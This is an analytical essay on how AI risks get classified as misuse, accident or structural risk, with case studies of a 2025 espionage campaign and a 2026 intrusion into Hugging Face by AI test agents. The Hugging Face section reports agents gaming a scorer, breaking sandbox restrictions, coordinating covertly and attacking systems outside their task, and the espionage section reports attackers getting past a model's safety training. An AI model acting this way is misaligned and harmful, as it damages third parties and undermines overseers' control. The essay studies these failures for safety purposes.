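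This is a sensible way to treat slow changes, and it goes beyond defining structural risk. But it assumes that structural harms leave time to adjust, as Karnofsky did when he set unemployment aside in 2016. The nuclear crisis that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described might leave no time. The World Internet Conference excluded military uses of AI from its study, so it did not test the scheme against that example.

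### Why DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment

Shah and colleagues are unusually open about what they leave out and why. They group risks by the remedies needed, and say that this is "not a categorization" because the groups overlap and some harms may fit none of them. For example, a misaligned system might persuade a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. They would start by combining the defences against misuse and misalignment.

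The paper covers only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because nobody can wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. It sets mistakes aside largely because of this limit, since ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely.

They admit two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something disastrous without realising it, and armed forces might deploy an unreliable system because they fear falling behind. In the second case, the system makes the mistake, but competition led to its deployment.

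The paper gives different reasons for leaving out structural risks. There are many such risks, each tends to need its own solution, and the solutions often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create. People may also disagree about what would count as a solution. For instance, how much inequality is acceptable is a political question, and Shah and colleagues think it needs a wider discussion.

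A developer is better placed to deal with misuse and misalignment because it controls more of the relevant steps. For misuse, DeepMind's staff first work out how an attacker could use a model to cause severe harm. They decide how capable the model would have to be to help significantly, then test it on tasks that stand in for the real attack. If the model does badly, they can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. Otherwise, they have to train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it, watch for suspicious requests and protect it from theft. A separate team then tries to defeat these measures.

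The tests are less exact than they sound. A threshold might be the point at which a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur build a biological weapon, and someone has to decide how much help counts as meaningful. Evaluators also can't test this fully, because doing so would require building a weapon.

Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model. This also makes it convenient to study, because an engineer with the right tools could in principle find it without knowing who will use the model or where. Engineers can't find structural risks by examining the model alone, because those risks depend on what everyone else is doing.

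These are good reasons for a technical team to specialise, but weaker ones for a whole company, because a large developer also lobbies governments, sets release dates and signs agreements with its rivals. Shah and colleagues accept that technical work is "only half of the picture" and that effective governance should complement it.

Their definition of structural risk also makes the subject easier to postpone. In the full version, the cause of a structural harm extends over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". The European railway timetables of 1914 fit this definition, because governments had years to loosen them before the crisis began, but no time left once it had.

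Reducing one of the two problems that the company chose can make the other worse, as the danger of AI-enabled coups suggests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this trade-off, but in practice they recommend making models more robust, controlling systems that may be misaligned, and above all good governance. If they are right, a company that succeeds with alignment depends more on the institutions that DeepMind's paper leaves to others.

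*Reframing AGI Threat Models* questions whether misuse and misalignment will stay distinct. Someone who misuses an AI agent will mostly give it a harmful goal and leave it to work alone. What the agent does next may look almost the same as if it had chosen the goal itself. This is a good argument for defences that work in both cases, such as monitoring what agents do. It is still necessary to know where the goal came from, because police can arrest a person who misuses an agent, whereas a misaligned model needs retraining.

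### What the documents owe to the 2019 article

Of these documents, only DeepMind's paper clearly acknowledges the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Shah and colleagues cite it when they explain that structural risks can result from the way society is organised. They also say their definition of misuse is similar to the one in the 2018 report on malicious use. Dafoe, now at DeepMind, worked on all three documents, so he could bring the ideas into the company himself.

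The acknowledgement shows where DeepMind's term came from. The article's effect on the company's work is less clear, because the paper cites it in a section that ends by excluding structural risks from the paper's scope.

Evidence of influence elsewhere is thinner. OpenAI's statement does not credit anyone for its three categories. The Safety Report names Dafoe among dozens of informal reviewers, but this does not show that he suggested the headings. The EU Code refers to the AI Act and to international approaches. Karnofsky had already listed misuse, accidents and "other risks" in 2016, so an institution could have added a third category without reading about structural risk.

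### Proposals to coordinate the pace

The race between developers was one of the main examples in the 2019 article, but DeepMind's paper does not include it among its examples of structural risk. Shah and colleagues mention it elsewhere, when they call for common standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety". Otherwise they take the speed of development as given. They think AI systems might soon speed up AI research so much that people would have very little time to notice new problems, and they suggest having AI do more of the safety work too.

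Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

There is a reasonable case for this condition, because if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But the condition also makes the policy least protective in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model when teams know one another's abilities. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would be far enough ahead to pause, and in a close race none would be.

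Companies can still stop for a while on their own, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training that summer after security incidents. A longer slowdown is harder for one company to sustain. In July 2026 a letter from employees in the industry asked for a coordinated pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar appeal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

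- Companies should let outside evaluators work inside them.
- The industry should coordinate how fast it moves.
- Governments should cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published by the company.

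Amodei's plan is much closer to the 2019 idea of structural risk than Anthropic's February policy is. He treats the pace as something no company can change alone. The promise to match shows how agreement might begin, because a company risks less by going first when a rival has said it will follow. But the two companies made firm promises only about evaluators. Neither promised to slow down by a particular amount, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree on.

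On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

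The accord supplies only part of one of the elements that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought an agreement needed, a way to check compliance. An external auditor could find out whether a company is following its own procedures. Controls, auditors and board committees are better suited to organisational failures like Uber's, and the accord could reduce accidents considerably. But these measures do not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so the companies would remain in the same race.

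The EU Code may do more about racing than the accord, although racing is not one of its compulsory risks. Competitors that sign it accept similar duties at the same time, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a rival will gain by skipping a test. Signatories also have to keep their safety frameworks at the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If one company finds a better method, the others may have to catch up. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to set them loosely.

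Checking compliance across borders is harder still. The World Internet Conference assessed how well prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The writing group called for joint testing of models and for ways to verify that companies keep their safety commitments. These proposals concern safety and do not address the pace of development, but governments would need both measures before they could trust a foreign rival to slow down.

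### The case against slowing down

One argument against a slower pace is that people would have to wait for the benefits. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AGI could plausibly raise living standards everywhere to a level considered respectable in a rich country, which would mean a tenfold increase in world economic output. They conclude that anyone who wants to forgo such benefits needs significant evidence.

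A rough calculation can compare delaying these gains with losing them to an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century, and a slower pace would delay the start by one year but not the end. The delay would lose 1 per cent of the total benefit, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. If the benefits last indefinitely but people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the break-even figure rises to nearly 5 points. Both figures would be lower if the calculation included everything else a catastrophe would destroy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

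OpenAI argues that developers learn by releasing models. The company says it treated GPT-2 with so much caution because it then expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It now sees progress as a series of steps, in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. A long halt would interrupt this process. But OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt, and it can learn more from each release if it has longer to study the results. Its argument is therefore much stronger against stopping than against taking the same steps more slowly.

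Politicians worry more about losing to other countries. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also warns that authoritarian states could pull ahead of democracies if they use AGI more effectively. The risk of falling behind is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a coordinated slowdown in which each side can check on the other.

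Others think companies can manage without an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The delay shows that companies sometimes act cautiously despite competition. It is weaker evidence of whether a company would wait if a rival were about to release something much better.

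Another risk is choosing the wrong rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Anyone drafting an agreement on pace would face this problem from the start, because they would have to decide what to limit. For example, a cap on computing power for training might do little to slow a company that improves its models by other means. Bengio and colleagues note that recent progress has increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

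## Can a single event be assigned to one category?

In January 2023 David Krueger, who had written the 2020 agenda on human extinction with Critch, objected to dividing AI disasters into accidents and misuse. He argued in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* that neither word describes what he expects, which is that developers will deploy AI recklessly and ignore the risks to everyone else. In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have known a disaster would follow, and "misuse" that someone intended it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects the people responsible to be ordinary and somewhat selfish, willing to accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

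Several researchers replied that people are often blamed for accidents. John Wentworth associated the word "accident" with industrial accidents, which he understood as the result of painfully obvious risks that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's 2025 paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" implied less blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

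Krueger called this a good point. But he feared that if people stopped talking about structure, they would ask only that developers be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended a simple distinction between outcomes that developers wanted and outcomes they did not. Byrnes needed it for talking to newcomers. When he describes an AGI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, people tend to assume he means a villain ordered it to, however often he corrects them. If a would-be dictator built an AGI but failed to align it, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the dictator's wishes make no difference if the AGI does not follow them.

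Another reader suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Bensinger expected this to backfire because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. He also wanted people to focus on the AI's properties rather than argue about its developers' psychology.

### Which disagreements are only about words?

Whether the word "accident" excuses anyone depends mostly on usage, which differs between fields. One reader said that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it seems to excuse drivers. Another said that people in aviation use it for any unplanned loss, without implying that engineers were careless or careful. Byrnes mentioned that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Writers who worry that "accident" implies no one was at fault can write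 "negligent accident".

To test whether Krueger objected to more than the word "accident", Byrnes asked whether he would still object if a browser extension replaced it everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AGI did not specifically intend. Krueger would, partly because the new phrase assumes that there is one AGI that somebody starts. This leaves out disasters that arise among many systems and many owners, which he and Critch had written about.

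Byrnes gave an example that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Two countries fight a war using AGIs that do what their generals ask, and everybody dies in the crossfire. The AGIs behave as intended, so Byrnes would not call the outcome an accident, but he would not necessarily accuse either side of misuse. He agreed with Krueger that the two words make a poor dichotomy for existential risk, but he regarded such cases as marginal and suspected that Krueger did not.

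Byrnes and Krueger also disagreed about what could prevent a catastrophe, and changing the terms would not settle that. Byrnes wanted researchers to work out a technical plan, which he called a manual, for building an AGI that stays under control. Krueger thought people could agree not to build dangerous systems, and that "never build AGI" would be easier to agree on than "wait until we can build it safely". Byrnes doubted that anyone could postpone AGI forever, so he thought somebody would eventually need the manual.

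Real failures are useful evidence because an investigator can ask whether the people involved lacked the kind of knowledge Byrnes's manual would contain, or failed to act on what they knew.

### From intent to pure accident

A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing a finer scale from law. Its five steps depend on what a person wanted and what they knew or should have known. The examples below are invented and concern a company that sells an AI agent for managing files.

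| Step | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | The company makes the agent delete a rival's files |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | It knows an update will delete some customers' files, but releases it to save money |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Its tests suggest the agent might delete files, and it releases the agent anyway |
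| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | It skips a routine test that would have revealed the danger |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | The agent fails because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have found |

Krueger expects disaster to come from the scale's three middle steps. Byrnes would call an AGI's escape from its makers' control an accident no matter how reckless they had been, while Krueger insists that "a known side-effect is not an accident". With the scale, they could agree on what happened without agreeing on whether to call it an accident. The scale also covers what Critch and Russell called willful indifference.

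The scale is harder to apply to a company than to a person. An engineer may have seen a warning her managers never heard about, so the same release could be reckless on her part and negligent on theirs. The scale also measures blame without identifying what caused the behavior. Suppose two companies are equally reckless, one because its chief executive enjoys taking risks and the other because a rival is about to launch a similar product. Replacing the chief executive might make the first company more careful but have no effect on the second.

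### How the MIT AI Risk Repository records causes

Another solution is to record several facts about each risk instead of choosing one label, as the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, does. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, count 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. An earlier version of the database had 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan.

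Each risk has three causal codes, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines:

- Entity records whether the harm comes from a decision or action by an AI system or by people.
- Intent records whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- Timing records whether the harm happens before or after the AI is deployed.

Every code also has an "other" option for unclear cases, so there are 27 possible combinations. A second classification sorts the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals.

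These codes separate a person's mistake from a machine's, which the word "accident" does not. But they have no obvious place for incentives. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" are subdomains, so the repository lists a race between developers as another subject alongside fraud and pollution. The three causal codes for a cyberattack would not show whether a race had made the attack more likely.

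Adding codes helps only if they include the right ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper now in the repository, describes each risk by seven attributes. These include intent and competency, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), but not incentives.

The same causal codes can describe past events. In one version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51 per cent of reported incidents were coded as intentional harm, and only 2 per cent had happened before deployment. Fraud, scams and manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. These figures reflect what people report as well as what happens. The victim of a faked video can go to the press, but outsiders may never hear about a failure inside a laboratory unless the company discloses it.

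### The espionage campaign of 2025

The spying that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 looks like a clear case of misuse. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the users tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic believed with high confidence that they were a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

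The group chose the targets and intended the harm. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that AI would reduce the human labour that attacks require.

Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or claiming to have found secret information that was actually public. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Making a system more reliable is a standard way to prevent accidents, but here it would have helped the spies.

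Anthropic took the steps expected in a case of misuse. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its methods of detecting malicious activity. According to its full report, a team that specialises in misuse carried out the investigation.

But Anthropic had also trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, and the attackers got past that training. From the company's side, a safety feature had failed. An engineer investigating an accident would ask why the training failed and whether better training would have stopped the campaign, even if the police had already identified everyone responsible.

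The role of wider pressures is less certain. Governments spied on one another long before they had AI, and the published account does not explain why this campaign began when it did. Still, a group that loses its accounts with one company can look for another supplier. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, but it thought the pattern probably held for other advanced models. If so, requiring every supplier to watch for such attacks would achieve more than bans by one company. Such a rule would not affect models that people can download and run themselves.

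Anthropic asks why anyone should keep releasing models that can do this. It answers that defenders need the same abilities, and says its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the attack. That is a benefit, but Anthropic also makes money from releasing models, and one case cannot show whether defenders or attackers gain more overall. Competition makes it harder to decide whether to release a model, because the spies could use a rival's instead.

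### The intrusion into Hugging Face in 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, at first had good reason to think it was a victim of misuse. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents. It described the intruder as an attacker and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

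Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were involved. It had been testing their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison soon described the event as accidental in a blog post, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), although the damage had not changed. Hugging Face could not have told from its own records whether a person had ordered the attack, and had to defend itself before anyone knew.

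OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents took part even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Some others declined to join.

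OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a primary cause was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR explains more specifically that the agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Like the cleaning robot that hides a mess, they pursued the score at the expense of the task, though the effort did not improve their score.

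Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment, because the agents' own reasoning showed that they were exceeding their task. Under the MIT codes, the entity is AI and the timing is before deployment, at least for the internal research model behind most of the attack. But an analyst could defend coding the break-in as either intentional or unintentional, because it was an expected outcome for the agents pursuing their goal and an unexpected one for OpenAI.

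Several of the causes were human decisions. OpenAI's technical report says that the training process had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent copied a hidden program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for the result. The hacking test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so fixing or removing the impossible ones could have prevented much of the trouble.

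OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the test with the usual ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the original test, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

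Staff had seen warning signs too. In late May an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded a shared service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

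The technical report describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but also says that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Both can be true. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI could hardly have been expected to know about, but the company already had evidence that agents were escaping their restrictions. On the five-step scale, the decision to continue after 27 June looks closer to negligence, or to recklessness if those who made it understood the danger. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board in early July, so people in the same company belonged on different steps.

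Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment. The records were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted.

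The independent investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, so most of the evidence of the company's failures comes from OpenAI itself. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but OpenAI still decided what to publish.

Competition may have contributed to the incident, since a laboratory in a close race has a reason to keep tests running, but OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons and offers little evidence either way. Events elsewhere suggest a problem larger than one careless team. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, as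 The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Pressure to hurry could explain this pattern, but so could similar training methods.

### What each label would lead an investigator to fix

One reader in the Krueger debate used guns to argue that the labels help identify remedies. Safety protocols can prevent an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better international relations can prevent wars. Krueger replied that AI is very different from guns. The two cases show a more specific problem with the comparison, since a single event can need all three kinds of remedy.

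| Label | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Identify the spies, ban their accounts and warn other targets | Find whoever ran the agents and restrict access to such models |
| Accident | Find out why the model's safety training failed | Stop rewarding cheating, remove impossible tasks, and isolate and monitor tests |
| Structural risk | Require all suppliers to watch for attacks, and discourage spying between states | Set common rules for dangerous tests, so that caution does not put one developer behind |

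Hugging Face found that safeguards against misuse can hinder an investigation while the cause is still unknown. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff had to use a model they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards. Providers could keep them and still help defenders, for example by verifying security teams before an emergency.

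After the intrusion, OpenAI addressed its organisation as well as its models. Besides changing its training and security, it promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Calling the intrusion an accident could have led an investigator to repair the models and ignore these organisational problems.

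Krueger's concern still applies in part. OpenAI's reforms should make one developer more careful, but they do not bind its competitors, and OpenAI says the risks need industry-wide attention. Shah's warning about the word "structural" is just as relevant. Someone who blamed the intrusion on a race between companies could excuse the decision to continue the test, and might leave the test's impossible tasks in place.

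An accident can also make misuse more likely by showing criminals what is possible. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and to become better at it than its own agents were. Some repairs protect against both accidents and misuse. For example, Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its data processing that the agents had used, which a criminal could also have used.

METR has proposed a way to investigate such incidents without choosing a label first. Outside researchers would lead or review the work, asking how far an agent's misbehaviour went, whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. Investigators asking these questions would probably have found the rewards for cheating. But the questions, as The Decoder summarises them, are mainly about the models, so an investigator would also need to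 ask why people kept a test running after an alert.

METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, which would help, and legal powers might help too. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. Those documents could show who knew about the warnings in May and June, and whether pressure from a deadline or a rival influenced the decision to continue.
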